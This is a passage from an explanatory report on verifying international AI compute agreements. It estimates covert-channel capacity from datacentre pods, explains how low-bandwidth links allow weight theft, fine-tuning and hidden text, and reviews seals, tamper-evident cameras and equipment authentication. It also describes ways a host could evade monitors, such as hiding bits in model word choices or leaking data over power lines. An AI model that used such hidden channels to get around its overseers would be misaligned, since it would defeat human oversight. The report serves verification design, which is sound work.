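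When the signal is much weaker than the noise, log₂(1 + SNR) is close to 1.44 × SNR, so the capacity is roughly proportional to the SNR. Each tenfold cut in the hidden link's data rate therefore requires another 10 dB of shielding or added noise. Going from 5 kb/s to 1 b/s would require 37 dB more, and the capacity would still not be zero.

### Weakening the signal and adding noise

A verifier can reduce the ratio from both ends. Let *P* be the power of the strongest signal that the host could send without sensors or inspectors noticing. Let *a* be the fraction of that power that gets through the barriers, and *J* the power of the verifier's noise at the host's receiver. The signal that arrives is at most *aP* and the noise is at least *J*, so

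*C* ≤ *B* log₂(1 + *aP* / *J*)

Sensors and inspections reduce *P*, metal and filters reduce *a*, and jamming increases *J*.

Suppose the host could use a band of 1 GHz and the verifier wants to hold it to 1 kb/s. Then log₂(1 + SNR) can be at most 1,000 divided by 1,000,000,000, or one millionth, which gives

SNR ≤ 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.00000069

This is about −62 dB, so the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. A limit of 5 kb/s requires about −55 dB.

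If a host could send 1 mW unnoticed from one rack to another with nothing between them, the verifier would need about 1.6 kW of jamming noise, more than a typical microwave oven produces. This assumes that the signal and the noise fade equally on the way. If a metal sheet between the racks weakened the signal by 40 dB, 160 mW of noise on the receiver's side would be enough. If better sensors also limited the host to 0.01 mW, the verifier would need only 1.6 mW.

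Metal and jamming add up like this only if the noise doesn't have to pass through the same metal as the signal. If the jammer is inside an enclosure and the host's receiver is outside, the metal weakens the signal and the noise equally, so the ratio between them stays the same. The metal then helps only once it has pushed the signal well below the natural noise outside. For links that leave the enclosure, the verifier therefore benefits from only the stronger of the two defences. MIRI's version of the formula doesn't make this distinction, so it overstates the protection against outgoing links.

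The noise also has to cover every frequency the host might use, because the host could transmit on any frequency left unjammed. The host must not be able to predict the noise, or it could subtract the noise at its receiver.

### Metal enclosures and jammers

Solid metal blocks radio very well. At 800 MHz, a signal loses about 9 dB for every 7 micrometres of mild steel, so in theory a sheet one millimetre thick weakens it by more than 1,200 dB. In practice, signals leak through doors, seams and openings. Some existing enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification weaken signals by about 100 dB between 100 MHz and 10 GHz, according to MIRI. An AI pod is harder to enclose because it needs strong airflow, thick power cables and many optical fibres.

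MIRI therefore proposes a cheaper enclosure, with sheet metal on at least five sides of the pod, mesh in the air ducts, and at least two right-angled bends in every duct or conduit. Inspectors can test it by switching on a jammer inside and measuring how much of the signal gets out.

One or more jammers inside the enclosure would point at the racks. Their signal would be far stronger than the racks' own radio noise but too weak to harm the electronics. The enclosure would also keep most of the jamming from disturbing radios elsewhere.

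Jamming creates a problem for the verifier too, because it drowns out the signals that the sensors are supposed to find. Military engineers deal with this through "look-through", which means listening despite one's own jamming. MIRI describes two forms of it:

- **Interrupted look-through.** The jammer stops for brief moments that the host can't predict, and the sensor listens. By the time the host notices the silence, its signal is already on the way to the sensor. The hidden link also works better during these silences, so they have to be short and rare.
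- **Continuous look-through.** The jammer never stops, but the sensor knows the exact noise pattern and subtracts it. MIRI cites an experiment in which ordinary radios removed 39 dB of the noise this way.

In the example with two racks, a 40 dB metal sheet and 160 mW of jamming, the signal reaches the host's receiver 62 dB below the noise. The verifier's sensor is on the transmitter's side of the sheet, so if the jamming is equally strong there, the signal is only 22 dB below the noise. Reducing the noise by 39 dB through subtraction would then leave the signal 17 dB above it, enough to pass the 14 dB alarm threshold used earlier for radio monitoring. The same noise can therefore disrupt the host's link without hiding it from the verifier. But subtracting noise across a gigahertz, in a metal box full of reflections, may be much harder than in the experiment.

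### Paths other than radio

Data can also leave a pod through power cables, sound, cooling water and optical fibre. This table gives the highest rates in MIRI's survey.

| Path | Highest measured rate | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300 kb/s from ordinary memory chips at very short range | Metal enclosure, jamming and sensors |
| Power line | 1 kb/s with software alone, several Mb/s with household adapters | Filters and added noise |
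| Sound in air | 800 kb/s over 0.7 m | Metal panels and bends in air ducts |
| Sound in solids | 17 Mb/s through 6.35 cm of steel | Air gaps and vibration isolation |
| Coolant | 4 Mb/s through layers of steel and water | A break where the water falls through air |
| Fibre | None given, but MIRI expects megabits a second | Optical conversion at the boundary |

The figures are hard to compare. A purpose-built radio would be far faster than a memory chip. The record rate for sound in steel came from a laboratory test with clean, flat surfaces, and nobody has shown it across a room full of racks. The coolant figure is for sound crossing layers of steel and water, not travelling along a pipe.

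**Power lines** seem to be the hardest of these paths to control, because the verifier can't simply cut them. A filter can block high frequencies, but it must let through the mains frequency of 50 or 60 Hz, and a filter that blocked everything just above that would waste too much power. Commercial filters designed to prevent eavesdropping typically let through frequencies up to several kilohertz. With 10 kHz of bandwidth and a signal as strong as the noise, the capacity is

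10,000 × log₂(1 + 1) = 10 kb/s

With a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, one cable's capacity is about 67 kb/s. MIRI's example pod has 64 cables, which together could carry between 640 kb/s and 4.3 Mb/s. With filters alone, the total would therefore be at least 100 times the target. MIRI proposes adding noise to each cable and using continuous look-through to check for signals, which it expects to reduce the capacity to tens of bits a second per cable. At 30 bits a second each, 64 cables would still carry almost 2 kb/s, a large part of the total allowance.

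**Sound** is easier to stop. A single metal panel weakens airborne ultrasound by about 88 dB, and each right-angled bend in a duct takes off another 15 to 25 dB. The verifier can stop vibrations from travelling through racks and floors by leaving air between the racks and putting vibration-absorbing mounts under them. Sound also travels slowly, so the verifier has plenty of time to use interrupted look-through.

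**Coolant** can carry both sound and electrical signals. MIRI suggests letting the water fall through open air into a tank inside the enclosure, so that no continuous column of water leads out. A transparent tank would also let inspectors see that nobody has run a cable through the pipe. Connecting the water electrically to the enclosure wall drains away electrical signals. Many cooling loops are sealed, though, and an operator who opened one would have to pump the water back up and keep it clean.

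**Optical fibre** can carry hidden data even when the host has declared the cable. A network tap reads the expected signal but may miss data sent in other ways, such as on extra wavelengths. Optical conversion removes this hidden data. A verifier's device at the boundary turns the incoming light into an electrical signal and uses that signal to produce new light, so none of the host's own light leaves the enclosure. A pod that only serves users needs only a few converters, while one that takes part in a large training run may need hundreds. If that is too many, MIRI suggests a sensor that switches between fibres at random, so the host never knows which one is being checked.

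Conversion copies the bits exactly, so it can't remove a message hidden in them. Cankaya and colleagues describe an "active warden" for this, a device that overwrites the parts of each data packet that the host could fill freely. It also holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, because their timing can carry a message too. If the warden released a batch every 10 milliseconds but let the host choose how many packets each batch contained, the host could still leak about 1.9 kb/s over a fast link through that choice alone. Cankaya and colleagues therefore also want to fix the number and order of the packets.

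If an agreement had to start quickly, MIRI would first address radio emissions from ordinary components and signals on power lines, because a host can send data through either at high rates without hiding any hardware.

The whole design comes from a three-week survey by one researcher, published in May 2026, which estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster. Nobody appears to have published a prototype. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a later draft, still lists look-through jamming, enclosures and power filters suitable for mass production as open problems. The calculations show that physics allows a limit of a few kilobits, but not that technicians could maintain it for years around thousands of hot, noisy racks that need constant repairs.

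### Is a few kilobits a second harmless?

MIRI's main argument for tolerating slow links is that modern models are huge. At one byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 560 billion bits. At 5 kb/s, it would take

560,000,000,000 / 5,000 = 112 million seconds

to copy, or about three and a half years. By then the model would probably be obsolete.

This figure is less reassuring than it looks. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that a thief willing to repair a model afterwards can compress it far more than usual. At the compression they tested, copying the model would take about six months.

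The host may also have more than one link. A 100 MW site like the one in the section on power has about 75 pods, and many of them may hold the same model. If each pod leaked a different part of it at 5 kb/s, the host could copy the whole model in 17 days, even without compression. To hold the whole site to 5 kb/s, the verifier would have to limit each pod to about 67 bits a second, which takes another 19 dB of shielding or noise. An agreement should therefore set the limit per site as well as per pod.

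However, using every pod would put the host at greater risk of being caught. If one of the eight racks in each pod contained a hidden transmitter, taking apart ten racks at random would give the verifier about a 74% chance of finding a transmitter. Taking racks apart doesn't help against links that use only ordinary components.

Wiping the machines' memory at intervals would limit how much data a host can bring in. Between monthly wipes, a 5 kb/s link could deliver about 1.6 gigabytes, enough for only a small model. Wipes don't stop the host from copying data out, since it can collect the pieces elsewhere.

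### Text needs very little capacity

A slow link is much more useful for text. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A typical model chooses from about 150,000 of them, so identifying one takes about 17 bits. A 5 kb/s link can therefore carry

5,000 / 17 ≈ 300 tokens per second

This adds up to about 26 million tokens a day, or roughly 200 long novels.

This capacity would be almost useless to a company that secretly wanted to serve the public. At 2,000 tokens a second per accelerator, a pod of 576 accelerators produces over a million tokens a second, so the hidden link could carry less than 0.03% of its output. But that would be plenty for a small group of officials or engineers, who could send in a question, let an undeclared model work on it for a day using the whole pod, and receive a two-page answer in about five seconds.

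Bulk copying needs a fast link, but hidden work with short results doesn't. Cankaya and colleagues see such work as the main remaining risk, and conclude that the verifier also has to check how the chips spend their time, for example through compute accounting. This seems right, because no achievable limit on hidden links would stop a short result from getting out. Even a link of 10 bits a second could deliver a two-page answer in about 40 minutes.

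### Training across a slow link

MIRI considers a few kilobits per second useless for ordinary training across several pods, and the arithmetic supports this. Usually, each group of chips works on different examples, and the groups exchange their proposed changes to the weights after every step. For a model with 671 billion parameters, each exchange is about 1.3 terabytes, which would take 68 years to send at 5 kb/s.

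Some newer training methods exchange data less often and compress it. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training across small groups of chips with ordinary internet connections of 100 Mb/s. In the simulation, 34 groups of 16 accelerators, with hardware costing about $31 million, could do 10²⁵ operations' worth of training, the level at which the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations. A hidden link at that speed would be a serious problem. At 5 kb/s, though, each exchange for the simulated 160-billion-parameter model would take about 40 days, even with the data compressed 150 times, so the host could make only about 18 exchanges in two years.

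But some methods for adjusting an existing model need hardly any communication. Each machine makes a small random change to the model and measures whether the result is better or worse. The other machines can recreate that change from a short number called a seed, so a message needs to contain only the seed and a score, however large the model is.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) used this approach in *SeedFlood* to fine-tune models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on 16 machines. The machines exchanged only about 400 kilobytes over the whole run, which would take 11 minutes to send at 5 kb/s. The method took 5,000 steps, compared with 500 for ordinary methods, so a host would need more computation to exchange this little data.

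*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) scaled up a related method to models with billions of parameters. On reasoning tasks, it performed about as well as GRPO, a standard way of training language models by trial and error. The researchers also trained a small language model from scratch, but this took up to a million random changes per update. At 32 bits per score, sending a million scores would take almost two hours at 5 kb/s, so training a large model from scratch this way still looks impractical. In *DART-ES* (October 2026), a later paper on fine-tuning, the machines again return only average scores.

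A single pod can fine-tune a model without a hidden link, so the link matters only if the host wants to combine several pods. Still, these results mean that the claim about training holds for building large models from scratch but not for improving them afterwards.

The host could also use the hidden link to bring in model updates trained elsewhere. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school maths problems from 76% to 91% with an update of just 26 bytes, which would take about 0.04 seconds to send at 5 kb/s. Another table in the paper gives the same model a starting score of 88%, so the gain may be smaller. But across six maths tests the average rose from 40% to 50%, compared with 55% when all the weights could change. Such a small update probably draws out abilities the model already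 has rather than teaching it much that is new. The host could still turn an approved model into one that nobody has tested, and wiping the memory would barely slow the host down.

This table shows what one link would allow at different rates. Each row also includes everything in the rows above it.

| Rate | Tokens per second | Time to copy a 70-billion-parameter model | What the host could do |
|---|---|---|---|
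| 10 b/s | 0.6 | 1,800 years | Send commands and short results, or load a 26-byte update |
| 1 kb/s | 60 | 18 years | Serve a few users, or combine pods to fine-tune a model |
| 5 kb/s | 300 | 3.5 years | Serve a small organisation, or load a million-parameter add-on in under an hour |
| 100 kb/s | 5,900 | 65 days | Copy large models within months |
| 100 Mb/s | 5.9 million | 1.6 hours | Train large models from scratch across several sites |

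The limit also depends on whose secrets are at risk. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that even a few leaked bits could matter in the checking facility, where the verifier's machines handle the host's data. This facility would therefore need much stricter protection.

### Limiting the declared network

A verifier can also limit the data rate of the cables it knows about so that they can carry text but not training traffic, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a small prototype with two servers, each with two A100 accelerators. The servers exchanged about 1 gigabyte a second during training and about 10 kilobytes a second while answering text requests. The paper proposes a limit of 1 megabyte a second (8 Mb/s).

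Generating images came close to this limit, with peaks of 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model exceeded it, so the rules would need an exception for loading models. A low-communication training method that exchanged data only once every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which made the training detectable.

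A more careful host might avoid such bursts. With the compression Rahman assumes, each exchange for a 160-billion-parameter model would be about 2 gigabytes and take about 36 minutes at the proposed limit. If the chips worked independently for several hours between exchanges, the host might stay within the limit and still make progress. Nobody has tested this, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that better training methods could defeat the limit. They also didn't test fine-tuning methods that send much less data.

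Larger sites may also need a higher limit. Assuming about two bytes per token, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 accelerators answering users need about 1.4 megabytes a second, more than their prototype allowed. Services that stream replies often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of extra data, which operators would have to strip out before the traffic reached the limiter. The prototype's monitor also ran on the host's own machines, whereas a real limiter would have to be a separate device under the verifier's control.

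If an agreement relies only on a speed limit of 8 Mb/s, a hidden link of 5 kb/s adds less than 0.1% to what the host can already send. Slow hidden links matter much more if network taps record the declared traffic and the verifier checks what it contains.

Even then, the declared cable may leak more than the hidden links do. A host can hide a message in its models' replies by making slightly different word choices. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that present methods of checking replies would still let a host hide about 0.1 bits per token. On a site with 200,000 accelerators running at full speed, this is about 40 Mb/s, or roughly 115 kb/s for a pod of 576. Cutting a pod's hidden links from 5 kb/s to 1 kb/s would therefore make little difference to how much the host could send out, unless the verifier can replay the host's work exactly and so detect changed word choices.

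## Seals and cameras that reveal tampering

Metal enclosures, filters, network taps and power meters work only if nobody alters them after inspectors leave. A large site has thousands of these parts, too many for guards to watch each one. Seals let inspectors check later whether anyone has opened a part.

A seal shows whether something has been opened, but it doesn't keep anyone out. The foil under the lid of a medicine bottle is easy to tear, but the next person to open the bottle will see the tear. Nuclear inspectors need more from a seal, according to *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Each seal needs an identity that nobody can copy, or the host could replace it with a counterfeit. It must also be impossible to take off and put back without leaving a trace.

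Even a perfect seal can show only that nobody has opened the equipment since it was sealed, so inspectors have to examine the equipment thoroughly first. If they seal a server that contains a hidden transmitter, an intact seal a year later means the transmitter is probably still there.

### The life of a metal seal

The IAEA has used the same basic seal on nuclear material and equipment since the 1960s. The IAEA's *Small device big effect* describes the seal as no larger than a coin, with a copper cap that snaps onto a metal base.

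Before sending a seal to a nuclear plant, IAEA staff number it, scratch random marks by hand on the inner surfaces of the cap and base, and record the marks. At the plant, an inspector threads a wire through the parts that must stay together, such as a hatch and its frame, brings the ends into the base and snaps on the cap, hiding the scratches.

On a later visit, perhaps years afterwards, an inspector examines the wire and the container for damage, since someone could leave a sealed door untouched and get in by taking off the back panel. The inspector then cuts the wire, fits a new seal and takes the old one to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. Staff there open it and compare the scratches with the record, which would expose a counterfeit even if it carried the right number.

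With this procedure, inspectors learn that someone has swapped a seal only after it reaches Vienna, and they have to keep it safe on the way. The IAEA has therefore developed a replacement, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the inspector takes three reference photos when fitting the seal, using a device with a special lens and light. On the next visit, the inspector takes new photos and compares them on the spot. The seal needs no battery or maintenance. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the new seal is gradually replacing the metal one.

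White and colleagues recommend replacing individual seals from time to time even if they look fine, because a seal that stays in place for years gives an adversary time to plan. The same reasoning applies to seal designs, since a weakness found in a design remains useful for as long as inspectors keep using it. Inspectors have used the metal seal for more than 45 years.

### Fibres, electronics and random particles

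Some seals use optical fibre instead of wire. In one type, closing the seal cuts some of the fibres in a bundle at random. The inspector shines light into the bundle, photographs the pattern it produces, and compares this with a photo taken at the next visit. Other fibre seals contain electronics that send pulses of light around the loop and record the time whenever the light stops.

That record is useful in a building where people open things every day. A broken wire shows only that somebody opened a rack since the last visit, whereas an electronic seal records the minute it happened, so inspectors can check whether a logged repair explains it. But an electronic seal needs power and contains a chip, which one side or the other may not trust. The IAEA has begun replacing its older electronic seal with a new model, which it had installed at eight facilities in four countries by mid-2025. It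 has also finished designing a wireless version. Inside an AI pod, a wireless seal would be one more transmitter to register, and any jamming there might drown out its signal, so a wired version seems better.

Inspectors can cover joints and screws with a clear resin full of tiny reflective crystals, let it set and photograph the way the crystals catch the light. Even the manufacturer can't choose where each crystal ends up, and so can't make a second coating to match. Engineers call such a marking physically unclonable. To check the coating later, inspectors photograph it again and use software to score how similar the photos are. The camera has to return to almost exactly the same position, which is difficult in practice. If the threshold for a match is too strict, dust and different lighting will cause false alarms, but if it is too loose, a good forgery might pass.

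The seal that White and colleagues built at Sandia is a transparent disc about 3 cm across, packed with chopped pieces of coloured beads that turn black when air gets in, revealing tampering. The pieces form a random pattern. If 100 visible pieces could each have one of five colours, there would be 5¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Two seals would never match by chance, so the only concern is deliberate copying.

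Making the seal last was harder. Of 83 prototypes, one turned black when it left the airless box where the team had assembled it, and four more when the team inserted the wire. The rest worked at first but darkened with age. Some looked tampered with after three or four months at room temperature, and at 55 °C the darkening was visible within four days. The team traced the problem to the soft plugs that the wire passes through. Under IAEA guidelines, seals should survive up to three years at anything from −50 to +150 °C. Datacentre conditions are less extreme, but the air behind a busy rack can exceed 40 °C for months, so a seal that works in an office might fail there.

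Adhesive labels that tear when peeled off can seal a rack for about a day, long enough for inspectors to finish examining it. Laser curtains detect anyone entering a defined area, so inspectors may not need to seal every container inside it. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had them at five facilities in four countries. A curtain might work well around a datacentre hall that has shut down, but technicians would set it off throughout the day in a working hall.

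### How easily people defeat seals

Researchers count a seal as defeated when someone gets past it without leaving evidence that the usual inspection would find. By that measure, seals have done poorly in tests. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covered 79 seals without electronics, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States defeated all 79 with quick, low-tech methods. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia reported on 94 seals, including electronic ones, and the team again defeated every one. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) assessed 198 more in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*.

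Defeating a seal took between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes, according to a press release from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added less than one second to the average time, although the researchers had expected expensive seals to do much better.

A team at Argonne National Laboratory, also in the United States, later published figures for 244 seals. A trained person defeated 90% of them in under three minutes each, and every one in under 44 minutes. The studies probably cover many of the same seals, so their totals shouldn't be added.

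Most of this work is over twenty years old, and newer designs such as the IAEA's may do better. But a state could practise on as many copies as it liked and wouldn't have to limit itself to low-tech methods.

The Argonne team concluded that procedure matters more than the device. A modest seal can give excellent security if people buy, store, fit, record and inspect it properly, but a sophisticated seal may be worse than none if people use it badly and trust it anyway. The Los Alamos study of 79 seals found that many needed only cheap modifications to become much better.

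In a datacentre, good procedure would mean locking up unused seals, keeping the reference photos where the host can't alter them, and teaching inspectors what subtle damage looks like. The verifier could also test its inspectors by secretly planting tampered seals. If it planted 30 over a year and the inspectors found 27, the best estimate of their success rate would be 90%, though with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. Without such a test, the verifier wouldn't know what chance of detection to use in the deterrence calculation.

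Using many seals can make up for the weakness of each one, but only if they fail independently. If a host has a 90% chance of getting past each seal unnoticed and has to open 20 of them, its chance of getting past them all is 12%. But a method that works on one seal will probably work on every seal of the same design, which would bring the chance back towards 90%. The IAEA therefore uses two different methods at important points, which shouldn't fail for the same reason. In its 2025 report, the IAEA mentions approving such a dual system for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

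An expert who can defeat a seal in four minutes must still spend those four minutes in front of it. If a guard passes once an hour, at a time the host can't predict, the guard has about a 7% chance of interrupting the work on one seal and about a 75% chance of interrupting at least one of 20 such attempts. A camera could cover all four minutes of every attempt.

### Cameras that a host cannot quietly edit

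The IAEA uses seals and cameras together. In 2023 it verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and monitored 165 facilities through remote data links. In 2022 it verified 25,600 seals and maintained 1,414 cameras. The seal totals count those that inspectors verified during the year, so the number in place at any one time may differ.

An ordinary security camera is of little use to a verifier because the host could edit the recording. A tamper-evident camera signs each picture with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. To stop the host from deleting pictures, the camera can also link each one to the last:

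*h*ₙ = hash(picture *n*, time, *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *h*ₙ is the fingerprint that the camera signs for picture number *n*, and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous picture's fingerprint. If someone changes or removes a picture, the next picture's fingerprint no longer matches. The host could still destroy the whole recording, but that would be obvious.

The signature shows which camera took a picture and that nobody has changed the picture since. It doesn't show that the scene was genuine or that the camera was still pointing at the right rack. Each camera should therefore be in view of at least one other, so that nobody can approach it without appearing in a picture. Every important seal should also be in view of two cameras.

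The secret key needs protection as well, because whoever extracts it can sign false pictures. The camera can contain sensors that erase the key when someone opens the housing. Inspectors add an ordinary seal on the outside, as the IAEA does with its surveillance cameras. Neither measure ensures that both sides can trust the chip inside the camera.

Power is a weak point because the host controls the building's supply. A 10 W camera needs a 720 watt-hour battery to run for three days. The lights also need backup power, unless the camera has its own infrared lamp. The two sides should agree how long an interruption can last before inspectors treat the area as unobserved and check it again.

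Overlapping views also help with ordinary breakdowns. A camera that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If two such cameras fail independently, both are down for only about 32 seconds a year. But cameras on the same power circuit or network switch will often fail together, so each camera needs its own circuit and switch. The IAEA reports availability above 99.9% for its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems, which it attributes to spare equipment and preventive maintenance. It bases this figure on failures per use, so the figure doesn't directly measure how long the cameras were down.

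### Reviewing the footage

A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes can be enough to watch a heavy cask of nuclear fuel, which nobody can move quickly. But it would miss a four-minute attack on a seal 60% of the time. A camera that takes a picture every ten seconds would photograph such an attack about 24 times.

Somebody has to look at all these pictures, which is difficult because there are so many. If each pod of eight racks has two cameras facing each other along the front aisle and two more behind, a 100 MW site with 75 pods has 300 cameras, more than a fifth as many as the IAEA maintained worldwide in 2023. At one picture every ten seconds, they produce about 2.6 million pictures a day.

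Software would have to review most of the pictures. The IAEA has authorised image analysis based on deep learning at seven facilities in Canada, and says it saves inspectors a great deal of time. In a datacentre, the software could look for people near sealed equipment and check whether the repair log has an entry for that rack at that time. A human reviewer would examine any visit with no matching entry. Reviewers should also look at a random sample of the pictures that the software ignored, since the host may find out what the software tends to miss.

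All this depends on the verifier seeing the pictures. The Hindu's *Iran* reported in December 2021 on a deal to replace IAEA cameras at a workshop near Karaj that makes centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran agreed to let the new cameras record, but an Iranian official said the IAEA wouldn't have access to the images until sanctions ended. Full memory cards would be stored under joint control. The recordings might still deter cheating if the host expects to hand them over one day, but they can't alert the verifier in the meantime.

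A datacentre's host would have reason to withhold camera footage, because it could reveal equipment layouts or what is on a technician's screen. One compromise would be to handle the footage like the network taps' records. The verifier would receive only signed fingerprints of the footage and could later review chosen periods of it inside the building.

### What to seal in a pod

Where seals are needed depends on the rule being verified. In a shutdown, the important seals are on the breakers, which inspectors have locked open to keep the power off. On a running pod, staff may have to cut the power in an emergency, so sealing the breakers closed would be dangerous. The seals there protect the machines and the monitoring equipment instead.

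This table gives rough numbers for a pod of eight racks. It assumes two power feeds and 18 server trays per rack, a meter on each feed, four other sensors, and four optical fibres leaving the pod.

| Item | What an intact seal supports | Seals per pod |
|---|---|---|
| Breakers, in a shutdown only | Nobody has unlocked the breaker and restored power | 16 |
| Rack doors, front and back | Nobody has reached into the rack | 16 |
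| Server trays | Nobody has removed or opened the tray | 144 |
| Cable joints on both sides of each network tap | Nobody has moved the cable to bypass the tap | 8 |
| Power meters, antennas and other sensors | Nobody has opened or replaced the device | 20 |

Inspectors need 32 seals to secure the breakers and rack doors of a pod that has been shut down, or 2,400 for a site with 75 pods. A running pod needs 44 if they seal everything except the trays, and 188 if they seal the trays as well. At 188 per pod, the site needs 14,100 seals, more than half the number the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023.

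If each photo check takes two minutes, checking all 14,100 seals takes 470 hours of work, or 110 hours if the trays are left out. Inspectors could instead check 300 seals at random each time, which takes ten hours, but as with racks, a sample of that size will probably miss a single bad seal. It seems sensible to check the few seals on taps and meters every time and sample the rest, because a bypassed tap could undermine the monitoring of a whole pod.

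Sealing every tray takes many seals, but it is worth considering because it reduces how much inspectors have to re-examine after someone opens a rack. Without tray seals, inspectors can't rule out that a technician who opened the door touched all 18 trays. If 17 tray seals are intact, inspectors have to re-examine only one tray.

Some equipment will need modifying before it can be sealed. A loop seal needs a hole in both the door and the frame, and many server trays have nowhere to attach one. A particle coating across the edge of the tray avoids drilling, but technicians would have to reach the edge without disturbing neighbouring trays, and inspectors would need room for a camera. The seals also must not block airflow.

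### Repairs and accidental damage

Unlike a sealed cask of spent fuel, which can stand untouched for years, a rack of accelerators has to be opened for repairs. If 5% of the 43,200 accelerators at the 100 MW site need a repair each year, technicians would carry out about 2,160 repairs a year, or six a day. Each repair breaks at least one door seal and one tray seal, so the inspectors would replace more than 4,300 seals a year for accelerators alone. Failed power supplies, pumps and network parts would add to this total.

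Before a repair, an inspector photographs the seals and compares them with their reference photos, because cutting a seal destroys any evidence of tampering it holds. The technician then replaces the part while a guard or camera watches. That surveillance is the rack's only protection until the inspector fits and photographs the new seals. The inspector also logs the numbers of the old and new seals with the serial numbers of the old and new parts.

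A site could save inspectors' time by doing each pod's repairs once a month. The average pod would need about 29 accelerator repairs a year, so an inspector would make 12 visits a year instead of 29. A failed accelerator would wait two weeks on average. If each failure stopped only the failed chip, the site would lose about 0.2% of its capacity, or 0.8% if each failure stopped the whole tray of four. A large training run might lose more, because one failure can interrupt many other chips. Grouping the repairs wouldn't save many seals, because most of the repairs would be in different racks.

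Emergencies need a separate rule. If coolant is leaking into a rack, staff have to open it at once, even if that means breaking a seal. They could report the opening within a few minutes and leave the rack in view of the cameras until an inspector arrives. A host could invent emergencies to get into its racks, so the agreement might require the inspector to re-examine the rack in full after each one.

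People will also break seals accidentally, for example by catching them with a trolley or a sleeve. A cheating host could therefore blame accidents for broken seals, much as it could blame software glitches for mismatched records. The verifier can't always tell whether a particular break was innocent, but it can count the breaks each month. If accidents break three seals a month on average, they would break ten or more in a month only about once in 900 months. A sudden rise would therefore justify a closer look even if every break had a plausible explanation. Counting breaks only catches clumsy attempts, because a successful attack leaves the seal looking intact.

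When a seal breaks, whatever the cause, someone has to re-examine what it protected. Nuclear inspectors can often measure the material again and confirm that it is all there. Servers are harder to check, because an inspector can count the chips and X-ray the boards but may not be able to tell whether someone has altered a chip. After a seal on a server breaks, replacing the hardware may therefore be the only way to remove doubt.

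### Could seals replace guards?

Few governments would welcome a rival's guards in their most valuable datacentres, so devices that reveal tampering are an appealing alternative. The IAEA's metal seals show that this can work in some settings, since an inspector can fit one and return years later to check it. The container datacentre that Harack and colleagues sketched would also rely on tamper sensors and have no resident guards.

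In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025), a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes something similar for whole datacentres. Tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access and entry controls with records they could check would prove that the building is physically secure. Security features in the chips would prove what software is running. Aarne says that much of this technology exists, but only as a patchwork that still needs research and common standards.

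*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) is more sceptical of seals and unclonable markings, treating them as one helpful layer of defence but not relying on them alone. A verifier doesn't know everything a highly capable adversary can do, so the draft considers complete protection against tampering unlikely in the near future, if ever. It therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards will watch the equipment for as long as it is in use.

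The Los Alamos and Argonne results support the sceptical view, at least for seals on their own. But the two positions overlap, since Aarne doesn't propose relying on seals alone and the draft would allow cameras or sensors in place of some guards. The remaining disagreement is over how many people have to be on site, which probably depends on what the datacentre is doing. In a hall that has shut down, nobody has a reason to open a rack, so any movement on camera is suspicious and a small team could respond. In a working hall with six or more repairs a day, somebody from the verifier's side has to be there anyway to cut and replace the seals.

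Inspectors also need access to the site. The IAEA stopped all its verification work on the ground in Iran in February 2026, according to its director general's statement to the agency's board that June (IAEA (2026)).

If the host keeps inspectors out of a site, they can't check whether the seals they left there are still intact. An AI agreement could let the verifier treat every seal on the site as broken if the host does so for more than a few days.

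## Trusting the equipment and protecting the host's secrets

A seal can show that nobody has opened a power meter since inspectors sealed it, but not that the meter was trustworthy to begin with. The verifier fears that the host has altered the sensors to hide cheating, while the host fears that a rival's sensors, which may sit beside its most valuable machines for years, are collecting secrets. Both sides must be able to trust each device, but measures that reassure one side often worry the other.

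### Authentication and certification

In arms control, authentication is how the verifier gains confidence that nobody has altered or replaced the equipment and that it reports the true state of what it monitors. Certification is how the host assures itself that the equipment is safe and won't reveal secrets. These definitions follow the US National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), which reviewed 15 years of joint research with the United Kingdom on checking nuclear warheads. In computing, authentication usually means checking a user's identity.

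*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) points out that the two tasks clash because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. Whoever has it last could tamper with it. New START, a 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, favoured the host. Inspectors who wanted to use their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining it and partly taking it apart while an inspector watched, and it stored the equipment between visits. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls certification a prime opportunity for tampering. This risk was probably tolerable under the treaty because the equipment was only a simple neutron counter, which inspectors used mainly to confirm that certain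 objects were not nuclear.

### What nuclear scientists learned

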